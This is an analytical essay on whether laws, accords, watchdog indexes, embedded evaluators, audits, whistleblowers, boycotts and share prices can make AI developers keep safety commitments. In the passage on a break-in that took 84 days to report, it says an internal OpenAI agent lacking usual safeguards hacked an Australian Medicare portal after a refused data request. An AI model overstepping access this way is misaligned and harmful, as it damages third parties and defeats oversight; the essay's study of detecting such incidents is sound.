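California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, turns some promises into legal duties. A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, and not make materially false statements about its compliance. It must report serious safety incidents to the state and may not retaliate against staff who report certain dangers. Only the state's attorney general can sue over breaches of the publication and compliance rules, and the penalty is up to $1m per violation.

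New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 take a similar approach.

The developer in the example would gain $10bn, so even a hundred violations, each fined $1m, would cost it only 1% of that gain. SB 53 probably does more by making breaches easier to detect than by fining companies. An official finding that a company broke its own framework would also give customers and journalists firmer evidence than a critic's reading of the rules.

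The law still lets companies write and change their own thresholds. After a material change, a developer has 30 days to publish the new framework and explain its reasons. The company in the example could apparently rewrite its policy a week before the release and publish the explanation three weeks after.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI broke California's SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it had complied. California does not appear to have brought a public case over this or any other release. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, which gives companies some reason to doubt that such laws will last.

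### An accord that nobody can enforce

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal safety controls, an external auditor and a responsible committee on their boards. According to NDTV Profit, the accord is voluntary and has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding".

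Nobody has a right to bring claims under the White House accord, as the unions did under the Bangladesh Accord. The companies also have little reason to expect new laws if they ignore it. The Associated Press reported that Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI. In October he put Jay Clayton in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force", but an official without legal powers over a release can do little more than complain.

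The accord could still have some legal effect through the older laws. A company that falsely told investors it had an independent auditor could be liable for misleading them, though it could avoid that risk by telling them less.

### When the state punishes a developer for its limits

All of this assumes that the state wants companies to keep their safety commitments. In 2026 the US government punished Anthropic for refusing to drop limits on the use of its models.

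Anthropic had a $200m contract with the Pentagon and was the first frontier AI company to put models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. After Anthropic refused to lift its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 27 February that they would remove the company from the federal supply chain. In March the Pentagon ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

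The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. On 27 August a federal court in California set aside one of them, because the law behind it covers sabotage by an adversary and Anthropic had openly enforced the terms of a contract. Judge Rita Lin also found that the government had wanted to make a public example of the company for criticising it, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

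On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported, and did not doubt the company's intentions. In their view, training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulating the product under the law. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought that honest and open restrictions were not the kind of risk the law was about.

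The appeals court's ruling does not bar Anthropic from working with the rest of the federal government. The company said it was considering whether to seek further review, and it still described the outcome as uncertain in its October prospectus.

These limits on military use were different from a promise to pause a dangerous model. But training models to refuse certain requests is one of the main ways developers prevent misuse, and the majority's reasoning could apply to other refusals that get in the department's way. This makes safety commitments harder to keep for a company that wants government contracts, and gives it a reason to promise less. The pressure could be greater on a dominant developer, because a government with no comparable model to buy has more reason to force that developer to drop its limits than to switch suppliers.

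## Whether outsiders can see that a commitment has been broken

Customers can't boycott a company, and an attorney general can't sue it, over a breach they don't know about. Outsiders can miss a breach because the promise was too vague for anyone to say what would break it, because the company acted in private, or because it rewrote the promise before acting.

These obstacles compound. If a breach involves all three, and outsiders have an independent 80% chance of getting past each one, they would recognise the breach only about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). The dominant developer with a secure lead, which could gain $3bn by releasing early and lose at most $4.5bn, would keep its promise only if the chance of recognition were above two-thirds.

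### What the public record shows about the White House promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked how many of the 2023 promises a member of the public could confirm. They used the wording of the eight promises to draw up 30 indicators, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. For each of the 16 companies that signed, they searched documents the company had published by the end of 2024 and gave it a point for each indicator the documents showed it had met. They did not count press reports or leaks.

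The average score was about 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored lowest at 13%.

Companies scored worst on protecting model weights from theft, with an average of 17%. Of the 16 companies, 11 got zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two of the three available points.

A company with excellent security could score zero if it disclosed nothing about its defences. Only one of the eight promises required companies to report to the public, and describing defences in detail may help attackers get past them. Some of the companies with zeros also develop few models of their own, so they have little to protect.

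High scores can mislead too. The average for helping users recognise AI-generated audio and images was 92%, but half the companies made no models that generate either and mostly got their points automatically. Meta got its point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting abuse there. Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct contradicted them, so a company could earn a point for a commitment it was breaking.

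The study is better evidence of how visible the companies' conduct is than of whether they kept their word. Well over a year after most of them signed, a careful search could confirm only about half of what they had promised.

It also shows that vague wording makes it hard to judge whether a company has kept its commitments. Two researchers scored every company separately and disagreed on 117 of the 480 scores, about a quarter, partly because they read the commitments differently. One commitment was to "empower" trust and safety teams, but nobody had said what that required. If two people using the same scoring sheet disagree this often, a company accused of a breach can usually find a reading under which it did nothing wrong. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state what evidence would count as keeping them, and that companies publish a progress report, perhaps after six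 months.

### Grades from a campaigning organisation

The summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) rates nine companies on more than their promises, using 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. The institute collected public evidence up to 3 June and sent each company a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged their grades.

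| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- |
| xAI | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F |
| Mistral | not graded | F |

No company has clearly changed its conduct because of its grade. Meta seems the most likely to have done so, since it published a more detailed safety framework and rose from sixth place to fourth. But Meta was also approaching legal deadlines in Europe and the United States, and several of its competitors expanded their frameworks at the same time. xAI failed to return the survey for the first time and its grade fell, although it already had a D and might have wanted to improve it. Small changes in grade or rank may not mean much, because this edition added two indicators and a new reviewer.

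The institute also campaigns, and in 2023 it organised an open letter asking AI companies to stop training more powerful models for six months. One of its 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company can therefore lose credit for disagreeing with the institute about policy, even if it has broken no promise. At least one of the reviewers also runs an advocacy group. These ties to advocacy give a company an easy way to dismiss a bad grade, although they don't make the grades wrong and the institute publishes the evidence behind them.

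The Index is more useful for spotting rewritten promises. It reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Anyone who has kept the old version of a public policy can compare it with the new one, so rewriting is probably the easiest of the three obstacles to overcome. Critics responded to Anthropic's new policy almost at once. Persuading customers that a rewrite is a breach may be harder, because the company can truthfully say it is following its current policy.

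Hidden conduct is a much bigger problem for this kind of research. The Future of Life Institute admits that it often can't tell whether a company has poor safety practices or just discloses little about them. It also has to assume that the companies' official reports are true.

### A break-in that took 84 days to report

In an internal test in June 2026, OpenAI set an AI agent to research public spending on medicine. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public files. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

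The break-in happened on 18 June, or early on 19 June in Australia. OpenAI discovered it on 11 August, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, and told the Australian government on 10 September. The company took 54 days to find out what its own agent had done and another 30 to tell the victim.

OpenAI sent its warning to the agency's inbox for security tips from the public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that nobody there noticed the email for almost 36 hours, and that the prime minister's office did not hear about it for nine days. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI for the delay. He also said the investigation would look at why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

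It isn't clear that the delay broke any promise. OpenAI had agreed at the White House to share information about dangerous capabilities, but that commitment had no deadline and did not obviously cover telling the victim of an attack. If OpenAI had made a more specific promise, such as to warn victims within a week of finding an intrusion, everyone could now see that it had broken its word.

The case also shows how much outsiders depend on the developer's own monitoring. OpenAI found the break-in by reviewing what it described as "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". If it had not looked, Australia might never have known. Victims sometimes notice first, as Hugging Face did in July, but they can usually see only that someone has broken in. They may not know that the intruder was an AI agent or which company was running it.

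The detailed timeline is public because a senator asked for the documents and a minister released almost 100 pages of emails and texts in November. The same month, California sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general alleged the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". If the alleged number is roughly right, most of those incidents received very little public attention.

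### Models that outsiders never use

The Medicare agent was running inside OpenAI, and outsiders learned about it because it broke into somebody else's computer. If it had misbehaved without leaving the company's own systems, they probably would not have learned about it.

Outsiders start testing a model as soon as a company releases it, but they can't test one that only employees use. The company holds all the records of what that model did, and might not publish a safety report until it decides to sell the model, if it ever does. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before staff start using a model widely.

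This matters more for a dominant developer, which can keep its best model to itself for longer. Anthropic's remaining duty to pause when it is in the lead applies to models that automate AI research. Outsiders can't tell whether that duty has taken effect without knowing how much of the company's research its models are doing and how Anthropic judged its rivals' progress. Only people inside the company have that information.

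### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator could see some of what outsiders can't. In September 2026 Amodei promised outside assessors standing access to Anthropic, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help attackers or competitors. Evaluators can look at that material and publish their conclusions. In principle, this solves the problem of the companies that scored zero on model security, since an evaluator could confirm that the defences exist without describing them to thieves.

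The access varies a good deal. The table gives the terms of the four arrangements that the companies or evaluators have disclosed in the most detail. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes the two at Anthropic. The terms at OpenAI come mostly from the evaluators' own announcements, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

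| Evaluator | What it can see | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams see, except customer data, privileged legal material and model architecture | Its findings, without approval; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can question publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Material for reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of one risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
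| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, for four months | Two reports; OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and selected tests of how they behave, for six weeks | Its own report after redactions, with no results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

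METR has six researchers at Anthropic, with company laptops and office space. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the researchers as they would with colleagues. This is a big improvement on the usual arrangement. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, for example, it worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what it published.

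METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, although companies supply access and computing credits. Transluce isn't taking payment from OpenAI either, but OpenAI covers the cost of computing. The evaluators still depend on the companies for access. Anthropic chose METR, and no law obliges it to continue the arrangement. Anthropic compared this arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but those examiners work for the government, and a bank can't choose or dismiss them.

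OpenAI also signed agreements with METR and with Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. It announced all four agreements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so its work will probably help OpenAI fix problems more than it helps outsiders learn about them.

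### A promise of access that fell short

Altman said in September that evaluators would get "employee-like access", but Transluce wrote that its access is "not comparable" to that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

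In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the agreements but thought they did not meet Altman's pledge. He also noted that OpenAI presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House accord, without mentioning the pledge. Those commitments are less demanding, so OpenAI can plausibly say it is keeping them.

He seems right that OpenAI has not yet delivered what Altman promised. But Altman never defined "employee-like", and OpenAI describes these agreements as a first phase, so it could still keep the pledge later. Outsiders noticed the gap within a day or so, mainly because the evaluators had insisted on the right to publish their terms. Transluce will also report what access it requested and what OpenAI refused. Such reports make it much easier for outsiders to see when a company is hiding something, even if they can't see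 what it is.

Good access doesn't guarantee that evaluators will find a breach. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days at OpenAI. They had so much to read that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered far worse than a human researcher's. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), team member Ryan Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' work was often wrong or overconfident. METR's six people at Anthropic have more time, but they face the same problem if they need to search billions of records.

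### Audits and the date of the promise

A third-party audit needs less access. The auditor checks a company's claims against its records at intervals, instead of staying inside the company to look for problems. METR had already done something like this for Anthropic before it began working inside the company. For its review of one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR had a version with five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public one, and answers to more than two dozen questions. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR tries to identify where its conclusions rely on evidence that the public can't see.

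Audits help most when a promise is specific and the conduct it covers is hidden. If a safety framework says that risks must be "acceptable", an auditor can check little more than whether a manager signed off on them. The Future of Life Institute found that companies' frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds and genuinely independent audits.

An auditor can also miss a rewritten promise. Suppose the developer in the earlier example changes its policy on 1 June and releases the model on 8 June. An auditor who arrives in July and checks the release against the current policy will find that the developer complied. To catch the breach, the auditor has to check the developer against every version of the policy in force since the last visit, and report each promise that was weakened shortly before it would have applied.

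### Staff who report breaches

Employees are better placed than any auditor to see that a commitment has been broken. They know what people inside the company understood a vague promise to mean, they use the internal models, and some of them see a new policy while it is still a draft. A company that wanted to rewrite a promise a week before a release would have to involve at least a few of them.

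Employees who know that a company has broken a commitment have good reason to keep quiet. The Future of Life Institute grades a company's whistleblowing policy separately from its treatment of people who speak up, because a decent policy may not protect anyone in practice. It rated Meta's policy as reasonable, but said that Meta undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. California bans retaliation against staff who report certain safety dangers, but an employee may not be sure whether a broken commitment counts as one.

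Staff who see a commitment broken could tell embedded evaluators, who already understand the technical details. This seems possible at Anthropic. At OpenAI, if an employee the company has not approved in advance approaches Apollo Research, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, so an engineer who wants to report a breach without managers finding out would be unwise to go to Apollo.

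Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule is defensible because employees can be mistaken and their remarks may be hard to check. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so publicly, but readers would learn very little from the refusal alone about what the employee had alleged.

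### Evidence that would settle the question

These arrangements are new. By the start of December 2026, METR had been inside Anthropic for less than two months, and Transluce was about to begin at OpenAI. The most convincing evidence that they work would be a case where an evaluator with standing access was the first to find a breach, and published it even though the company would have preferred to keep it quiet. One such case would show that evaluators can detect breaches this way, but not how often they do.

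If evaluators report no breaches, the company may have kept its promises, or the evaluators may not have seen enough. A company could help people tell the difference by planting fake breaches in its records and letting the evaluators report how many they found. A report of no real breaches would be reassuring if the evaluators had found nine out of ten fake ones, but would mean almost nothing if they had found only two.

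Another way to estimate how many incidents go undetected is to compare two independent searches. Suppose the company finds 30 incidents in a year and the evaluators find 20, with 15 on both lists. The evaluators found half of the incidents the company knew about, so they probably found about half of all incidents, which suggests a total of 40. The two lists contain 35 different incidents, so both searches missed about five. This assumes that incidents missed by one search are no harder for the other to find. In practice, incidents that are hard for the company to find are likely to be hard for the evaluators too, so the real number missed would probably be higher.

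## What customers and investors do after a breach

Companies lose far more of their market value when they deceive their own investors than when they pollute. This suggests that markets may do little to punish an AI developer for risking a catastrophe because, as with pollution, many of the people harmed would probably have no dealings with the company. Even if outsiders detected a breach and fully understood it, L, the yearly loss they impose, could be close to zero.

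### How economists measure lost trust

Researchers usually estimate the reputational penalty for a company's misconduct with an event study. They find the day the news came out and compare the change in the company's share price with the change in the whole market. If the shares fall 6% on a day when the market falls 1%, the "abnormal return" is −5%. For a company worth $100bn, that is a loss of $5bn. They then subtract the fines and damages the company is likely to pay, and treat the rest as the reputational penalty.

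Share prices reflect the profits investors expect in all future years, so the result corresponds to L × d/(1 − d) in the formula, the present value of the whole penalty, rather than to L alone. It leaves out p because the method covers only misconduct that has already come to light.

The method doesn't measure trust directly. If investors also learned from the news that the managers were less competent than they had seemed, the reputational penalty includes the resulting loss.

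### False accounts and pollution

*The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) covers all 585 companies that US authorities pursued for false accounts between 1978 and 2002. Legal penalties averaged $23.5m per company. But among the 384 companies with enough data, shares fell by an average of 38% over the days when news of the case came out.

The companies lost about $38 of every $100 of their market value. Roughly $9 of that was a correction, because the false accounts had made the companies look more valuable than they were, and roughly $3 was expected fines and settlements. The remaining $25 or so was lost reputation, meaning that investors expected lower sales and worse terms from lenders and suppliers.

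A few very large losses pull up the average, and the median company lost about 30%. The losses also fit Klein and Leffler's theory, because companies that relied more on promises no court would enforce suffered larger reputational penalties.

By contrast, Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005) found in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* that companies that broke environmental laws lost only about as much market value as they paid in legal penalties. The asset manager Mirova gives details of the sample in its summary of the research, published under the same title.

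| | False accounts | Environmental violations |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 585 companies, 1978–2002 | 478 violations, 1980–2000, with documented fines for 148 |
| Who is harmed | Mainly the company's own investors | Mainly people outside the company |
| Share prices measured | On each day of news about the case | Over two days around the first press report |
| Loss of market value | 38% on average | About the same as the legal penalties |
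| Reputational penalty | Over 7.5 times the legal penalties | Little or none |

Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the pollution study with more recent data. They found smaller falls in share prices and still no statistically significant reputational penalty on average. Wehrly worked on both studies, so the second is not fully independent.

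The two kinds of misconduct differ in more than who gets hurt. False accounts undermine the numbers that investors use to value a company, so a large fall in its share price is hardly surprising. A few pollution disasters may also have brought severe penalties that don't show up in an average over hundreds of cases. Both samples include only companies that got caught.

### Why leaving doesn't protect strangers

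A supplier that stops dealing with a dishonest company protects itself from being cheated, but a customer who stops buying from a polluter still breathes the same air. The pollution falls only if enough customers leave to make the company change its behaviour, and each customer knows that their own departure will make little difference.

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the dominant developer releases its model without the promised safeguards against cyberattacks. A bank may be a likely victim as well as a customer, but canceling its contract would not protect it. Criminals could still use the model against the bank, which would have lost its best tool for finding security flaws.

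The developer's choice would depend on which of the two penalties it expected. A surplus of $50bn a year is worth $450bn today if d is 0.9. If the market punished the breach as it punishes false accounts, the developer would lose about a quarter of that, or $114bn. With p at 0.8, the expected loss would be $91bn, nine times the $10bn it would gain from the breach. If the market punished the breach as it punishes pollution, the developer would have little to fear except legal penalties, which are currently very low.

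Some AI breaches look more like false financial accounts because they hurt customers. If a company used a hospital's confidential files after promising not to, the market might punish it much more heavily than for a breach that didn't hurt customers.

Supporters of outside pressure can reply that a company that breaks a safety promise has also lied, whereas a factory can pollute without having promised anything. If the lie made customers doubt the company's other assurances, the penalty could be larger than the pollution studies suggest, though probably still much smaller than the penalty for false financial accounts.

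### When companies give in to boycotts

A boycott can still succeed if the company gives in before it has lost much money. The sociologist Brayden King tested this in *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008), using boycotts of American companies between 1990 and 2005. Companies were more likely to concede when the boycott attracted a lot of press coverage, or when their reputation or sales had already been declining.

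King has since argued that the typical boycott has little effect on sales, because most people who support one don't change what they buy, and many were never customers. Press coverage of the boycott can do more harm, because it reminds investors, regulators and possible recruits of the accusation every day. Managers can often end the coverage by making a concession.

Press criticism can still put some pressure on a dominant developer, because journalists don't need a substitute for its model to criticise it. But managers can ignore criticism if they are sure nobody will act on it. Ending the coverage is also of limited value to the company, so criticism is more likely to win a new committee or a clearer policy than to delay a model worth billions.

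### The advertisers who left Facebook

The 2020 advertising boycott of Facebook is a useful test because no other social network had the same reach. Advertisers could still buy ads from Google or on television, so Facebook was less dominant than the developer in the example.

In June 2020 a group of American civil rights organisations asked companies to stop advertising on Facebook for July, in protest at how it handled hate speech. More than 1,000 companies joined, including Unilever and Coca-Cola. Facebook's shares fell about 8% on 26 June, the day Unilever announced its decision, but had recovered by early July.

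Facebook had more than eight million advertisers, most of them small businesses. It said its 100 largest advertisers provided 16% of its second-quarter revenue. If all 100 had joined the boycott for all of July, Facebook would have lost about $1bn in revenue, and many of them never joined. Its revenue from July to September was about $21.5bn, 22% more than a year earlier. The pandemic had pushed a lot of shopping online, so Facebook might have earned even more without the boycott, but the loss was clearly bearable.

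The organisers got some of what they wanted. Facebook said it would label rule-breaking posts that it left up as newsworthy. It also agreed to an outside audit of its figures on hate speech and created a senior job overseeing civil rights. The organisers said these steps fell well short of their demands. According to The Information, Mark Zuckerberg told employees that Facebook would not change its policies over a threat to a small part of its revenue, and that the advertisers would soon be back.

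He seems to have been mostly right. The concessions required little of Facebook, and it announced the new labels on the day its shares fell, which fits King's finding about publicity. The boycott also had an end date, so Facebook could wait for it to pass. Small advertisers depended on Facebook to reach their customers and had little reason to stop advertising there.

### The campaign to leave ChatGPT

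ChatGPT's users had a much easier choice in early 2026. On 27 February, hours after the Trump administration moved to cut off Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon with AI for classified work. Critics thought OpenAI had accepted terms that Anthropic had refused on principle, and a campaign called QuitGPT urged people to stop using ChatGPT.

The app-tracking company Sensor Tower estimated that US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% on 28 February from the day before. US downloads of Claude rose 37% on the Friday and another 51% on the Saturday, and it became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store.

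Those percentages compare one day with the next, so they can't tell us much about how long people stayed away. Deleting an app also doesn't cancel a subscription, and some people who downloaded Claude probably kept using ChatGPT. Business customers take longer to switch and each brings in much more money, but app figures mostly exclude them.

OpenAI responded quickly. On 2 March Altman said the announcement had looked "opportunistic and sloppy" and that OpenAI was changing the contract. The new wording prohibited the Pentagon from intentionally using OpenAI's systems for domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI kept the contract, though, and critics doubted the new wording would prevent much. Some of OpenAI's staff had also objected, so pressure from customers may only partly explain the change.

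This was not clearly a breach of a safety commitment, but the campaign shows that people will sometimes leave an AI company over harm to others, at least when leaving takes a few minutes and a comparable product is free. Far fewer would probably have left if Claude had been a year behind.

OpenAI's later revenue figures don't show whether customers punished it for the incidents of summer 2026. The Business Times reported in August that OpenAI's annualised revenue had passed $40bn. In late September Axios, citing unnamed sources, put its annual recurring revenue near $70bn. Growth of that size in six weeks is hard to believe, so at least one of the figures may be wrong, or they may measure different things. Neither figure suggests a large loss of customers, but OpenAI might have grown faster without the incidents.

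### A warning to Anthropic's investors

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published an open letter called the MisAnthropic Statement. It said that Anthropic was "not a safe AI company". Constantin (2026), in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, and Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* describe three charges:

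- Anthropic warns that AI systems able to improve themselves could escape human control, but presents its own progress towards them to investors as an advantage. Its prospectus describes a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps build the next.
- It dropped its promise to pause on its own in February.
- It lobbied to weaken AI safety bills in California and New York while publicly supporting stronger oversight.

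Only the second charge clearly concerns a broken commitment. The first is about hypocrisy, although Anthropic could say it has always argued for building dangerous technology carefully rather than leaving it to others. The third depends on what Anthropic asked legislators to change, because a company can support a law and still have good reasons to oppose parts of it.

Combs (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* that at least 80 people had signed the petition. They included the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, and Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, also signed.

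The statement's signers agree on so little that they are harder to dismiss as a faction, but they probably wanted different things from Anthropic. Someone who wants AI built faster is unlikely to have signed because Anthropic weakened its promise to pause. The statement ended by urging people to reject what it called Anthropic's reckless attempt to amass power, and Anthropic had no obvious way to satisfy the signers. The Facebook boycott, by contrast, came with a list of demands, so Facebook knew what it could do to end the pressure.

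Combs reported that Anthropic did not immediately respond. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reported that the company had defended itself against a similar accusation in September, after Jacob Coxon's resignation, by saying it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reported that Amodei told the audience at the share listing on 19 November that "an obsession with safety and public benefit" had been in Anthropic's DNA from the start.

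### What the share price can't tell us

Investors still bought the shares. Anthropic priced them at $83 on the day of the statement, above its earlier range of $70 to $78. The shares rose as much as 34% when trading opened on 19 November, and closed at $97.17, about 17% above the offer price. The company raised roughly $81bn, the most of any share offering on record, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026).

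The $83 price doesn't show that investors are indifferent to safety promises. An event study needs a market price from just before the news, and Anthropic's shares had never traded on an exchange. The company and its banks had chosen the $83 price, and banks usually collect orders for days before a price is set. Most buyers had probably decided before they could read the statement.

Newly listed shares also often jump on their first day, because companies and their banks tend to set the offer price below what people will pay. That week, Altman said demand for AI shares far exceeded supply. The main US indexes, however, fell to seven-month lows over worries about AI. Nobody knows how Anthropic's shares would have done on a calmer day or without the statement.

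The statement also contained little that investors didn't already know. Nine months earlier, Anthropic had publicly dropped its promise to pause, and its prospectus warned at length about dangerous AI. If investors had already taken this into account, an open letter repeating it would barely change the price, even if the original breach had reduced the company's value.

Investors may even have liked the policy change, because someone who cares only about profit would pay more for a company that is less likely to delay its products. In that case, the breach that the statement presented as a scandal would have raised Anthropic's value.

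### What shareholders can vote on

Investors who buy Anthropic's shares cannot vote in stricter safety rules without the founders' support. The seven co-founders own a company called Founder LLC, which holds a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. All the ordinary shares together carry the other 49.9%, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Each founder also has about 1.6% of the votes through ordinary shares, so the seven control about 61% if they all agree.

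The special share's weight adjusts to stay at 50.1% of the vote when Anthropic issues more ordinary shares, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. A majority of the founders, which is four people, normally decides how to cast that vote. According to the prospectus, as quoted in Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*, buyers cannot change the outcome of a shareholder vote or a director's election "regardless of how they vote". Even if every outside investor wanted Anthropic to restore its promise to pause, the founders could refuse.

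The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, appoints four of the company's seven directors. Anthropic created it to keep the board from caring only about profit. The trust can't dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, but the directors it appoints are a majority of the board and could presumably do so.

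The trust is an internal safeguard, and outsiders have no say in how it acts. NPR reports that all seven founders and a majority of voting shareholders could dissolve it. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees might act together to neutralise the trust in a dispute over delaying a risky model.

This structure also protects Anthropic from investors who want it to take more risks, who are probably the larger group. Tallarita expects that when a safety decision hurts profits, the share price will react and investors will push back. The founders can ignore this pressure. Anthropic warned in its filing that its decisions might conflict with shareholders' financial interests, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The structure therefore makes it easier for founders to keep a promise if they want to, but it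 also makes it harder for shareholders to stop them from breaking one.

Shareholders can still sell, and a lower share price would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money again and reduce the wealth of its employees, who held about $232bn of its equity after the listing. Selling takes no money directly from the company, because another investor buys the shares. Anthropic will probably need investors again, because it lost $104bn in the first nine months of 2026, much of it from a one-off charge, and has promised to spend far more than $81bn on computing power. Investors had more leverage before the offering than they will have while the money it raised lasts.

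### Evidence that would show the size of the penalty

Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, economists could run an event study the next time it breaks a safety commitment. The news would have to be a surprise and arrive on a day without other important announcements. The breach would also have to endanger only people who don't do business with the company, since the share-price reaction to a leak of customers' data would reflect a different kind of penalty.

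One breach wouldn't be enough to detect a small penalty in share prices. Suppose Anthropic's shares typically move 4% a day for unrelated reasons. A fall would have to be about 8% to stand out clearly, which is $120bn at the offering's valuation of $1.5tn. In the earlier example, with p at 0.8, a loss of $12.5bn, or less than 1% of that valuation, would be enough to deter the breach. It would take more than 90 similar breaches to distinguish an effect that small from ordinary price movements. A study of share prices could therefore detect a penalty as severe as the one for false accounts, but it could easily miss one just large enough to deter a breach.

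Sales records would be more useful. If a developer broke a promise, researchers could compare contract renewals in the months before and after, and check whether the customers who stayed had negotiated lower prices. The researchers would need a comparison group, such as the customers of a rival that had kept a similar promise, because renewals also depend on new models and prices.

The same records could show how much dominance matters, if the developer was far ahead at finding security flaws but not at drafting contracts. After a breach, security teams and law firms would read the same news. If renewals fell by 10% among law firms but only 1% among security teams, the most likely reason would be that security teams had no good substitute. If renewals fell by similar amounts, customers would be more willing to give up the best model than the case against outside pressure assumes. Developers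 have these records but little reason to publish them.

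## Whether staff, suppliers and critics can act together

A dominant developer can survive one engineer's resignation, but if half its engineers stopped work on the same day, it probably couldn't finish its next model. A collective sanction is a penalty that many people or companies impose together, so that the target can't easily replace those who withdraw. Medieval merchants had guilds to organise their embargoes, but the staff, suppliers and critics of AI companies have nothing similar.

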